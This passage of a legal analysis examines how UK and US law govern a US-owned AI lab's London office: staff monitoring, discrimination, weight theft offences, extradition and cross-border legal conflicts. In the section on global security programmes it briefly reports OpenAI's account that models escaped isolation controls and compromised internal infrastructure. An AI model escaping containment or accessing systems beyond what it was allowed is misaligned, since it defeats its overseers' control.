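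Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor who examined the group's access system would presumably see how it treated LondonCo's researchers, because LondonCo uses the same system. Nobody has yet tested how far the audit extends to an English affiliate's own premises and records.

The heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so no American court could make a parent apply it to LondonCo. But a parent that improves its internal controls would very likely do so for the whole group, because a separate system for London would be more work.

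### What British law stops the parent doing to staff

LondonCo's researchers keep their British rights even if the people monitoring them are in California. UK data protection law applies to LondonCo as their employer. It can also apply directly to the parent, because it covers organisations abroad that monitor the behaviour of people in Britain.

The law allows a good deal of monitoring. Protecting very valuable weights is a legitimate purpose, and LondonCo doesn't need its researchers' consent, which would be of doubtful value anyway because employees can't easily refuse. But the monitoring must be necessary and proportionate, and LondonCo normally has to tell staff what it collects and why. Before starting high-risk monitoring, such as software that scores each employee's behaviour, it must assess the risks to staff in writing. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepts covert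 monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, for example during a short investigation of a suspected crime.

A lab could easily justify logging who opened the model weights. Recording everything typed on every laptop would be much harder to justify, and reading a researcher's messages to her doctor would be harder still. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights, whose decisions British courts take into account, found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't checked whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring went.

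In February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers, because it could have used less intrusive methods. A lab has a better reason to put a fingerprint reader on a server room, but it would still have to explain why a card and a code weren't enough. Fines for the most serious breaches of data protection law can reach £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

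Sending the logs to California is a transfer of personal data abroad. Britain's "data bridge" arrangement with the United States allows this if the American recipient has certified that it follows certain privacy rules and its certification covers staff data. Otherwise, LondonCo and its parent need a contract with approved safeguards.

Of the parent's US security practices, vetting may fit least well in London. Employers can order a basic criminal record check, which shows only unspent convictions. Fuller checks are reserved for listed kinds of work, which do not include ordinary AI research. LondonCo would also commit an offence if it made a candidate request her own police record and hand it over.

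Under the Equality Act 2010, race includes nationality. If the parent barred every Chinese citizen from its newest model as company policy, LondonCo's Chinese researcher could claim direct discrimination, which an employer generally can't defend by showing a good business reason. The Act has an exception for proportionate steps to safeguard national security, but LondonCo would have to show that a blanket ban met it. Checking every researcher for foreign government ties would be safer, though a check applied to everyone can still be unlawful if it disadvantages one nationality without justification.

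Suppose the parent's software flags the Chinese researcher because he downloaded an unusual number of files the night before a flight to Chengdu. The security team can suspend his access from California immediately, and LondonCo would probably be justified in keeping it suspended while it investigated. But LondonCo needs a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss him if he has worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal (two years, falling to six months on 1 January 2027). A fair procedure usually means letting him answer the allegation. He can also ask for the data the company holds about him, although LondonCo may withhold parts if disclosing them would damage an investigation into a crime. If the decision to dismiss him were fully automated, he could demand that a person reconsider it.

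These rules could occasionally keep a real spy employed for a few more weeks, but LondonCo can cut off his access to the model weights in the meantime.

### How far LondonCo's directors can resist

The Companies Act 2006 requires LondonCo's directors to promote the success of LondonCo, exercise independent judgement and take reasonable care. They owe these duties to LondonCo, even if they are Americans on the parent's payroll.

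The directors' duty to promote LondonCo's success does little to stop the parent from imposing security rules. While a wholly owned company is solvent, its success is largely whatever benefits its only shareholder. If the parent wants tighter access rules, LondonCo's directors can hardly object that the rules slow down research the parent is paying for. They would have a better reason to refuse an instruction that threatened LondonCo's ability to pay its debts or would make it break the law. The parent's approval can't make unlawful monitoring lawful, and a director who ignored clear legal advice might not have taken reasonable care.

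The duties also don't work very well when a LondonCo director thinks the group's security is too weak. She can raise it at a board meeting, and might have a duty to if LondonCo faces serious losses. But she can't change the parent's access system, and the Act gives her no separate duty to protect Britain's national security.

### Does one global programme protect London better?

The companies have a strong practical case for running one security programme across all their offices. If researchers in London, Zurich and San Francisco can all reach the same weights, a thief will target the office with the weakest controls, so a strict rule that covered only King's Cross would just send him to another office. The parent can also fix a vulnerability at every office in minutes, whereas a British inspector would have to work through LondonCo.

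A single system also lets a single failure spread. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the July attack began when the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them, and the models compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure before reaching Hugging Face. No published account suggests that a separate British standard would have prevented this, but the attack makes it harder to argue that a large parent company's programme is good enough because it is large.

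The claim is weaker on how much security a lab should have. A global programme will be consistent, but the level of security it provides depends on what the parent is willing to pay for. Google considers its recommended security levels effective only if the entire frontier AI field adopts them, and Anthropic says it can't follow its industry-wide recommendations alone. A binding minimum standard could help solve this problem, and OpenAI now asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

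Britain couldn't impose a minimum security standard on every AI lab, but labs could comply more easily with a short British standard than with a detailed rulebook. The standard might require labs with researchers in Britain to protect their most capable weights against insiders recruited by states, and let the parent company decide how. LondonCo would still use the parent's system, but the parent could no longer exclude this threat from it. The parent's global programme is probably the better way to deliver security in London, but that is a poor reason to let the parent alone decide how much security London needs.

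### What British officials can see and influence

British officials, like anyone else, can read the published frameworks, which are fairly informative about thresholds but much less so about whether the controls work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, describes the new SL2+ level as a welcome addition but the governance section as thin and external accountability as limited. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI calls Anthropic's new risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

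Anthropic shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, some of whom may be in London, and in some cases with outside reviewers. It plans to have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. No British authority has a right to see the unredacted reports, and the memoranda with the British government don't create one.

Still, British authorities have some knowledge of the labs' security in London and some influence over it. NPSA and NCSC can advise the labs, and ministers can set conditions on a takeover or a classified contract. The ICO can demand documents about how LondonCo monitors its staff, and can inspect its premises in some circumstances. It could learn a lot about the insider-risk programme this way, including what the parent collects and who in California reads it.

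The ICO protects personal data, so it can fine LondonCo for monitoring its researchers too closely or for failing to secure their personnel files. It has no general power to make LondonCo monitor them more, even if weak monitoring would let one of them steal the model weights.

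## Theft of model weights from a London office: whose criminal law applies

If a LondonCo researcher stole the weights, both countries could probably prosecute him, Britain because he acted in London and the United States because the file came from an American server. They would need each other's help, since the thief would be in Britain and most of the records in the United States.

Suppose a foreign intelligence officer offers the British researcher money for LondonCo's newest model, which the American parent trained and owns. The researcher has permission to run experiments on the weights in California but not to copy them. He bypasses the restriction, copies the weights to a computer in King's Cross and takes them home on a disk. He then hands the disk to the officer in a London hotel.

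### Taking trade secrets for a foreign power

The most obvious British charge is under section 2 of the *National Security Act 2023*, in force since December 2023. Prosecutors would have to prove four things:

- *He did something with the secret.* Obtaining, copying, recording, keeping or disclosing it is enough, and so is giving someone else access.
- *It was a trade secret.* Experts in the field must not generally know the information, its commercial value must depend on that, and it must be the kind of information that people could reasonably be expected to protect.
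- *He had no authority.* Nobody entitled to allow his conduct had done so, and he knew this or ought to have known.
- *There was a link to a foreign power.* Either he acted for or on behalf of one, and knew or ought to have known it, or he intended to benefit one.

Model weights fit this offence much better than they fit export law. Section 2 covers "any information, document or other article", so nobody has to decide whether a file of numbers is software or technology. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of the Act*, give an example in which an employee discloses an AI trade secret to someone who works for a foreign power, and both commit the offence. The officer in the hotel would therefore be guilty too, but if he had diplomatic immunity, Britain could do little more than expel him.

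The link to a foreign power can be indirect, through a company, so being paid by a start-up wouldn't protect the researcher if he ought to have realised that a government was behind it. The Act also makes no exception for allies, so he could be guilty of the same offence if he leaked the weights to the Pentagon against his employer's wishes. There would be no offence if the parent itself chose to give the Pentagon a copy, because it is entitled to make that decision.

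The maximum sentence for the theft is 14 years. Section 18 sets a higher maximum, life imprisonment, for preparing to commit it, and police who arrested the researcher on the Friday could accuse him of that offence.

Prosecutors could add other charges under the Act, such as assisting a foreign intelligence service or accepting its money. They would find it harder to use section 1, which carries a life sentence for obtaining "protected information". This means information to which access is, or should be, restricted to protect the UK's safety or interests. A model retrained on secret defence data would qualify. Access to a commercial model is restricted mainly to protect its owner's business, although prosecutors could make a decent argument that section 1 covers one as good at cyberattacks as Mythos.

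### Whether it matters that the parent owns the weights

The offence in section 2 does not depend on who owns the trade secret. The researcher acted in London, so the section covers him even though the weights belong to a Delaware corporation and came from a server in California.

The secret must be in the possession or control of a "UK person" only if all the conduct took place abroad. UK persons include British nationals, anyone who lives in the UK and companies incorporated there. LondonCo is a UK person even though its owner is American.

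Suppose an employee of the parent in California steals the weights for a foreign state and never deals with anyone in Britain. If LondonCo holds a copy in a British data centre, prosecutors could argue that the secret is the information in the file, which LondonCo possesses even if the thief took a different copy. If LondonCo's staff can only send the model questions, it would be hard to argue that LondonCo controls the weights. British law would then probably not apply, and Britain would have little reason to prosecute even if it did.

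### The Computer Misuse Act and the dishonest insider

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to gain unauthorised access to a program or data on a computer, whether or not a foreign state is involved. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or five if the person intended to commit a further serious offence, such as the one in section 2 of the National Security Act. The Computer Misuse Act covers the American server because the researcher was in England when he used it.

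His lawyers would say that he had a valid password and permission to work with these weights. The House of Lords dealt with a similar argument in 1999, when the United States sought the extradition of a man called Allison. An American Express employee in Florida could open any customer's account but was authorised to look only at those assigned to her. She looked at others and passed on the details for use in a fraud. The judges held that permission to see some data is not permission to see other data of the same kind.

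The case of LondonCo's researcher is a little different because he had permission to use the file, but not in the way he did. But the Act treats copying data as a form of access, and the test is whether the person had consent for access "of the kind in question". A rule setting out who may run experiments on the weights and who may copy them would therefore help prosecutors a good deal.

These charges matter most if the buyer is a competitor with no state behind it, since section 2 would not apply. Ordinary theft would not cover the weights either, because confidential information is not property that can be stolen. The court held this in *Oxford v Moss* (1979), where a student took an exam paper, intending to return it after reading the questions. Prosecutors could charge LondonCo's researcher with fraud by abuse of position, which carries up to ten years in prison, and with stealing the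 disk if LondonCo owned it.

### The Economic Espionage Act and conduct abroad

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 contains two main offences. Under 18 U.S.C. 1831, a person commits economic espionage by taking or passing on a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent that works for one. Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832, need not involve a foreign state, but prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. The maximum prison term for each count is 15 years for economic espionage and 10 years for theft of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

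Under 18 U.S.C. 1837, both offences can apply to conduct outside the United States if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed an act in the United States in furtherance of the offence.

Because the researcher is British, his case would depend on whether any act in furtherance of the theft took place in the United States. US prosecutors would argue that the server in California read the file and sent it to London on his command. He would reply that he was the only person acting and that he never left England. The prosecutors probably have the better argument. In *Motorola v Hytera* (2024), a civil case, a US appeals court held that a Chinese company had committed such an act by marketing products containing stolen secrets at US trade shows.

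The location of the copy and the nationality of the thief affect the two countries' laws differently:

| Theft for a foreign state | Section 2, National Security Act | Economic Espionage Act |
|---|---|---|
| The British researcher in London takes the American copy | Applies | Probably applies, because the server was in the United States |
| The British researcher in London takes the British copy | Applies | Applies only if some act took place in the United States |
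| The American researcher in London takes the British copy | Applies | Applies, because she is a US citizen |
| An employee in California takes the American copy | Applies only if a UK person also possesses or controls the secret | Applies |
| A foreign hacker in a third country takes the British copy | Applies if LondonCo or another UK person holds it | Applies only if some act took place in the United States |

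Even a theft of the British copy might fall under US criminal law if the researcher had to log in through the parent's access system in California. A court would have to decide whether an automatic password check counted as an act in furtherance of the crime.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

No court in either country appears to have tried anyone for stealing a frontier model's weights for a foreign state. The closest case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked for Google in California. He was a lawful permanent resident of the United States and copied Google's files there, so section 1837 was not an issue.

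Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account over about a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files described the hardware and software of the data centres in which Google trains large models. During this time the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used Ding's Google pass to make it look as though Ding was at the office.

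In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August. The espionage statute requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this for the period from May 2022 to April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only later in 2023. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria had earlier ruled that the statute does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft.

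On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint gives his fine as $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing too. Neither appeal seems to have produced a ruling yet.

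LondonCo's researcher would be easier to convict of espionage, because he gave the disk to an intelligence officer. But prosecutors would have to prove who the officer was, and MI5 might not want to explain in court how it knew. If police arrested the researcher on the Sunday, before the meeting and with the disk still in his flat, prosecutors would need messages or payments to show whom he meant to help. Without that evidence, an American case could fail on the same point as Ding's. A British case might fail too, although it could succeed if prosecutors proved that he was acting for a foreign power and ought to have known it.

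Other insiders have also received short sentences. UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023) reports that Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer, got two years for conspiring to commit economic espionage for China, while Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the US, got 20 years. An appeals court upheld Zheng's conviction in *United States v. Zheng*.

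Punishing the organisation that wanted the secret is harder still. In 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how the companies spent years disputing whether they had been validly served with a summons.

Sanctions avoid that problem. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up investor) and three linked companies under a 2023 law on the theft of American trade secrets. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the measures may include freezing their US assets. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan. The law protects the secrets of US persons, so the US government could use it against a foreign company that profited from a theft in King's Cross, provided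 the weights belonged to the American parent.

### How MI5, the police and the FBI would divide the work

The parent's security team would probably notice the theft first, because it runs the monitoring. It could call the FBI, and LondonCo could call the police or its contacts at NPSA. The FBI has staff at the American embassy in London, but they have no power to search a flat or arrest anyone in Britain.

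MI5 can't arrest anyone either. It would investigate the foreign officer and decide with the police when to intervene. MI5 and the police might want to watch the hotel meeting to identify the officer, while the lab would want them to seize the disk before it got there. Counter-terrorism police, who also investigate state threats, could arrest the researcher without a warrant on reasonable suspicion. They could hold him for 48 hours, or longer if a court agreed. The Attorney General would have to consent to a prosecution in England.

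Much of the evidence would be in the US parent's logs, which record who opened the file and where it went. As the victim, the parent could simply give the logs to the British police and provide an engineer to explain them in court.

If a witness or company in the United States won't cooperate voluntarily, British prosecutors can send a mutual legal assistance request to the Justice Department under a 1994 treaty. An American court can then order someone to hand over documents or give evidence. The US can make requests to the UK under the same treaty. The process often takes months, which is too slow for finding a disk but usually acceptable for preparing a trial.

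### Getting the researcher's messages

The police would also want the researcher's private email, which may well be held by an American company such as Google. The UK and the US can get it in different ways.

The FBI could ask an American judge for a warrant. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data it controls even if the data is stored abroad, so it wouldn't matter if Google kept the emails in Ireland.

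The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements that allow foreign authorities to seek data directly from American providers. The first, the UK–US Data Access Agreement, has been in force since October 2022. It allows British police to get an order from a British court and serve it on Google in California, without a mutual legal assistance request. The agreement covers serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least three years, which include the offence in section 2 of the National Security Act but not the basic computer misuse offence.

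Britain may not use the agreement to target American citizens, US permanent residents, American companies or anyone located in the United States. British police could therefore use it to get the British or Chinese researcher's emails, but they would need mutual legal assistance or help from the FBI to get the American researcher's emails, even though she lives in London. They also could not use it to demand the parent company's internal records or a copy of the weights.

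The agreement survived the 2025 dispute over Britain's secret order to Apple about encrypted data. Two Republican members of Congress, Jim Jordan and Andy Biggs, urged the US government to terminate and renegotiate the agreement the year after its renewal, PYMNTS reported. Britain then agreed to drop the order, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*. Either side can leave the agreement on 30 days' notice, according to IAPP's *US lawmakers find bipartisanship in opposition to UK's order*. Neither government appears to have given notice since the dispute, so the agreement seems to be still in force in December 2026.

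### Who would try him

British and US prosecutors have had an agreed procedure since 2007 for discussing cases that both could bring. Britain would have strong reasons to try this one, because the researcher, the office, the hotel and the police witnesses are all in London, and section 2 covers everything he did. US prosecutors might still want to prosecute him if the theft was part of a larger operation against US labs.

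US prosecutors would then have to request his extradition, which Britain allows even for its own citizens. The conduct must be a crime in both countries and carry at least a year in prison. Conduct outside the United States must pass a further test. In *El-Khouri v United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that this test depends on where the person acted, not where the effects were felt. A judge would therefore imagine the case in reverse, with someone in New York stealing weights from a British company's server in Britain. Section 2 would cover that theft because a UK person held the secret, so the request should pass.

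The researcher could also argue that he should be tried in Britain. A judge can refuse extradition on this ground if the researcher did much of the relevant activity in Britain and extraditing him would not be in the interests of justice. Lauri Love, whom the United States accused of hacking its government's computers from his home in England, won on this argument in 2018. The High Court also found that extradition would be oppressive because of his health. LondonCo's researcher might have a weaker case if he were healthy, but he could delay extradition for years.

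If a British jury acquitted a suspect, Britain could not extradite that person for the same offence. But a foreign verdict doesn't prevent a second trial in American courts, so an American researcher tried in Britain could in theory be prosecuted again after returning home.

UK and US criminal law would not help much if the thief were a Chinese citizen who had already returned to China, because China does not extradite its own citizens.

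### What these laws expect of the lab

None of these offences requires LondonCo or its parent to protect the weights. If LondonCo left the file in a shared folder and a spy took it, the spy would be the criminal. Company officers can be guilty of an offence under the National Security Act through neglect, but only if the company itself has committed one, and here LondonCo would be the victim.

The US Economic Espionage Act gives the owner a reason to be careful, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Defence lawyers can use this requirement, and Ding's lawyers argued that the documents he took were not trade secrets. Access logs, signed confidentiality agreements and a rule against copying would strengthen the case at trial, but prosecutors might be unable to prove the charge if the parent company had let hundreds of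 employees download the weights.

The British offence demands less of the owner. The test is whether people could reasonably be expected to take measures to protect information of that kind, "whether or not it is actually subject to such measures". A court could therefore convict the researcher even if LondonCo's security was very poor. LondonCo would still need to have taken reasonable steps to protect the weights to sue under Britain's civil trade-secret regulations, for instance to get an injunction against a company that was using them.

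Ministers could give the British copy some extra protection by designating the data centre a "prohibited place" under section 8 of the National Security Act. They would have to consider this necessary to protect the safety or interests of the UK, and could take into account the information stored there. Anyone who knowingly entered the building or accessed it electronically without permission would then commit an offence, whether or not a foreign state was involved. But designation would not require the operator to improve its security.

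## When UK and US requirements conflict

The US Commerce Department could order LondonCo to deny its British researcher access to a model, and a British minister could forbid LondonCo to comply. No court has authority over both governments. English courts won't enforce another country's export rules, and American judges usually treat a foreign prohibition as a reason for leniency rather than a complete defence. Unless one government backed down, LondonCo would have to break one country's law, and its choice would probably depend on which government could harm it more.

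UK ministers have twice faced a similar conflict, over turbines for a Soviet gas pipeline and over Apple's encrypted backups. An employer can also face conflicting requirements when the two governments are not in dispute, because obeying a US rule about nationality may be unlawful discrimination in London.

### The Siberian pipeline dispute

In December 1981 President Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, in response to martial law in Poland. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to western Europe, and several European companies had contracts to supply equipment for it.

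On 22 June 1982 the Commerce Department amended the EAR, the regulations that still govern American technology in London, to extend the ban to US affiliates abroad and foreign companies with American contracts (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The new definition, which the European Community (1982) quoted in its formal objection, included any company that Americans owned or controlled, wherever it was organised, so it would have covered LondonCo.

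John Brown Engineering, a turbine maker in Clydebank, was British-owned, but the ban applied to it because it built its turbines under licence from General Electric and relied on American parts.

Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, responded under the *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980*, which lets ministers forbid companies to comply with certain foreign trade measures. On 30 June he made an order naming the relevant parts of the EAR as damaging to British trading interests. Another trade minister, Peter Rees, told MPs that this was a legal preliminary and did not release anyone from a contract (Hansard, 1982). On 2 August Cockfield then directed four companies not to comply: John Brown, Smith International (North Sea), Baker Oil Tools (United Kingdom) and AAF. The last three belonged to American groups, so ministers have already used the Act on companies structured like LondonCo.

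Cockfield told the House of Lords that the embargo was "repugnant in international law" (Hansard, 1982). He limited his directions to companies that had signed their contracts before the ban because he did not want to escalate the dispute. The opposition supported him, and one peer said about 3,000 British jobs were at stake.

The US government punished companies that delivered. In August it banned Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, and Creusot-Loire, a French manufacturer, from buying any American goods or services. The French government had ordered Dresser France to deliver, so the US was penalising the company for obeying the law of the country where it operated. The Commerce Department's orders, published as *United States* (1982), also covered firms in Italy, West Germany and Britain.

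John Brown received a lighter penalty because American officials feared that a full ban could destroy the company. In September they barred it only from American oil and gas technology. The British government could stop John Brown from obeying the ban, and Margaret Thatcher had insisted in Glasgow, "We want to deliver, we shall deliver". But *U.S. softens ban* (the Press, 1982) reports that further turbines were late because the US ban stopped an American firm from supplying a vital part. The British government couldn't make that firm, General Electric, supply it.

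A Dutch court reached much the same result as British ministers, but without a special statute. Sensor Nederland, a US-owned Dutch company, refused to deliver equipment for the pipeline because of the ban. In September 1982 a judge in The Hague ordered it to deliver, holding that American ownership did not give the United States jurisdiction over the company.

The governments settled the dispute politically. Rees told MPs that NATO foreign ministers had met in Canada that autumn and agreed on the need to end it quickly and prevent another (Hansard, *Siberian pipeline project*, 1982). The ban also had critics in the United States, but an attempt in Congress to overturn it failed in September. Reagan lifted it in a radio broadcast on 13 November, which he noted in his diary (*Diary Entry*, 1982). He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, though France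 denied being party to any agreement. The Commerce Department dropped the penalties, but the United States never accepted that it had lacked the power to impose them.

### Whether ministers could use the 1980 Act for an AI lab

The Act is still in force. Ministers can use section 1 against a foreign measure that regulates international trade if it applies to things done outside that foreign country by anyone carrying on business in the UK. The measure must also damage or threaten British trading interests. "Trade" includes any kind of business activity, so AI research by a commercial lab qualifies. Ministers can make the first order quickly, though either House of Parliament can annul it.

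The Act could therefore cover a US order that restricted what LondonCo did in King's Cross. It would be much less useful if the parent simply cut off a model in California:

| What Washington does | Could British ministers forbid compliance? |
|---|---|
| Orders LondonCo to keep its British researcher away from the British copy of the weights | Yes, by a direction to LondonCo |
| Orders the parent to cut off remote access to the American copy | No, because the parent acts inside the United States |
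| Demands LondonCo's access logs, stored in London, for an investigation | Yes, under section 2, if no court case has begun |
| Forbids LondonCo's American researcher to work on a project | Not in a way that would help her, because she would still face prosecution at home |

Section 2 also lets ministers block demands for documents in a court case if handing them over would prejudice British sovereignty or security. But the group's main access logs are usually in California, where the US government can get them from the parent company.

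Disobeying a direction can be punished by a fine, which has no upper limit in the Crown Court, but not by prison. A foreign company commits no offence by what it does outside the UK. Breaking US export law can lead to prison, so LondonCo's directors would have good reason to fear US penalties more, especially if they were American.

LondonCo could also easily get round a direction. The Act lets ministers forbid compliance with the US order, but LondonCo could say that it had locked the researcher out under its own security policy. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the US order was the real reason.

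British and US law already conflict over some sanctions. Rules that Britain kept from its EU membership forbid British companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran unless ministers give permission. LondonCo is subject to some of the same sanctions because of its American owner. If a Cuban company asked to buy access to a model, LondonCo could break US law by selling it, or British law by refusing because of the US sanctions. Companies in this position usually try to find a commercial reason for refusing.

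No minister appears to have proposed using the 1980 Act when Britain lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Act would have done little good because Anthropic ran the models on servers outside Britain's control, whereas in 1982 the finished turbines were in Scotland.

### Britain's order to Apple

The Apple dispute began in January 2025, when the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. The notice concerned iCloud, where Apple's customers store phone backups. Users could turn on Advanced Data Protection, which kept the encryption keys on their own devices, so Apple could not read the backups even if it received a warrant.

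The notice applied to iCloud users worldwide and was not limited to the encrypted feature, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. That account comes from a document of "assumed facts", which the Investigatory Powers Tribunal drew up so it could hear the case without confirming any secrets. The notice did not allow bulk surveillance, and officials would still have needed warrants to access anyone's data.

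After the order leaked in February 2025, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users. It also challenged the notice in the tribunal.

The American reaction was hostile. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress that neither Apple nor the British government had told her about the order. She said forcing a company to open Americans' encrypted data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy (Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2025)). She asked her lawyers whether the order was compatible with the UK–US Data Access Agreement, which bars Britain from demanding Americans' data. Senator Ron Wyden's office (2025) published a draft bill to tighten the law behind that agreement.

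In July a British technology official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". Gabbard announced on 19 August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' protected data. The Home Office issued a new notice in September, which the Financial Times reported on 1 October. *Apple launches new legal challenge* (Henrys, 2026) describes the new notice as covering the backups of British users but not American users.

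Apple's first case ended because circumstances had changed, and it brought a second in July 2026. Until November the Home Office refused to say whether any notice existed. The judges noted that much of the story was already public, including statements by Gabbard and President Trump (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). On 19 November they confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027.

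Apple argues, among other things, that Britain can't order interception of communications outside the UK and that the Investigatory Powers Act doesn't let ministers dictate which security features a company offers, according to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* (2026). A ruling on the first point would also matter to AI labs because it could show how far a UK government notice can govern systems in California.

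### What the Apple case suggests about ordering an American lab

Ministers were able to issue an order to Apple, an American company, but Apple responded by withdrawing a product from British customers. An American lab could comply with many unwelcome orders from London in the same way, by doing less in Britain. It might remove its weights from the British data centre or give London staff less access to new models.

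The US government also got the order narrowed within months, apparently without going to court. The second notice lasted longer, presumably because it did not cover American users. A British order to an AI lab would similarly be more likely to last if it covered only conduct in Britain.

The secrecy rules also caused a conflict. Shortly before the September hearing, Wyden and a Republican congressman, Warren Davidson, wrote to the tribunal. According to Carmichael and colleagues, the two said that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in detail with Congress. If ministers gave LondonCo a secret order about its parent's model, they might have to decide which American officials could know about it, and any who were left out would probably resent it.

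The Apple case is only partly comparable, however. The Home Office wanted Apple to keep a way to access its customers' data, which American politicians saw as an attack on Americans' privacy and on the security of an American product. An order to put LondonCo's copy of the weights on isolated machines would make American property harder to steal, and the US government might even welcome it. An order to keep a copy in Britain against the parent's wishes, or to hand one to AISI, would be much more likely to cause a similar dispute.

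### When a US nationality rule meets the Equality Act

Under section 9 of the Equality Act 2010, race includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *The Equality Act 2010 Code of Practice on employment* lists nationality and national origins under separate headings, and the difference matters when an employer applies US export rules. A researcher born in Chengdu who later became a British citizen has British nationality but Chinese national origins. The EAR treat him as British. If LondonCo restricted him anyway because of where he was born, he could bring a claim based on his national origins.

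British citizens can bring claims too. If a US rule barred all "foreign persons" from a model, LondonCo's American researcher could keep using it but her British colleague could not, and he could claim that LondonCo had treated him worse because of his nationality. The June 2026 order did not quite create that situation because, read literally, it also shut out Anthropic's American staff in London.

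Obeying American law is not in itself a defence to a discrimination claim under the Equality Act. Schedule 23 allows nationality discrimination that a British enactment requires, or that is necessary to comply with a condition imposed by a British minister, but it does not mention foreign governments. Ministers could bring LondonCo within this exception by adopting the American restriction as a condition of their own, but the British government would then be barring its own citizens from the model on the US government's behalf. The exception is limited to nationality, so it would still not cover a claim about national origins.

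LondonCo could rely instead on section 192, which allows proportionate steps "for the purpose of safeguarding national security". A third possible defence is that the job requires a certain nationality. LondonCo would then have to show that the requirement was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

An employment tribunal tested all three in *Mr N Narli v Babcock Integrated Technology Ltd* (2024). On 8 August 2022, Narli, a mechanical engineer with British and Turkish nationality, started work on a contract for Britain's new nuclear submarines. Three days later Babcock ended his engagement because he was a dual national. Its security aspects letter, which sets the security conditions of a contract, barred anyone who was "not a UK National" from certain material. Babcock had read this as excluding British citizens who held a second nationality.

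The tribunal ruled for Narli. It accepted that Babcock had acted to safeguard national security, and that the conditions in the letter ultimately came from the Ministry of Defence. But the letter didn't exclude dual nationals, so Babcock had gone further than ministers required. Babcock could also have asked its customer what the words meant, or requested permission to employ him, which would probably have taken two or three weeks.

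This was a first-instance decision about a British contract, so it doesn't bind other tribunals or settle how they should treat a US rule. But it suggests difficulties for a lab. The tribunal looked at the decision-maker's actual reason, so a LondonCo manager who excluded the Chinese researcher to avoid an American fine might not have acted for national security. The judges also doubted that complying with a contract was necessarily a legitimate aim, because the contract might itself be discriminatory. A lawyer could make the same argument about a foreign export rule.

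LondonCo would have one advantage over Babcock if the American restriction clearly applied to the researcher. It would still need to show that it had looked for a less discriminatory solution, such as a US licence or one of the EAR exclusions for employees. While it waited for a licence, it could give him comparable work on another model.

Tribunals can award unlimited compensation for discrimination, and a frontier researcher's salary could make the award large. But it would probably still cost a lab much less than a serious breach of US export law, so most labs would presumably obey the US rule and defend the discrimination claim.

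### How British defence companies have managed

British defence companies have dealt with this problem for decades under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US State Department's rules on military technology. ITAR has traditionally been stricter than the EAR about dual nationals, because it takes account of every nationality a person holds. A British company might need American approval before an employee with a second nationality could see an ITAR-controlled drawing.

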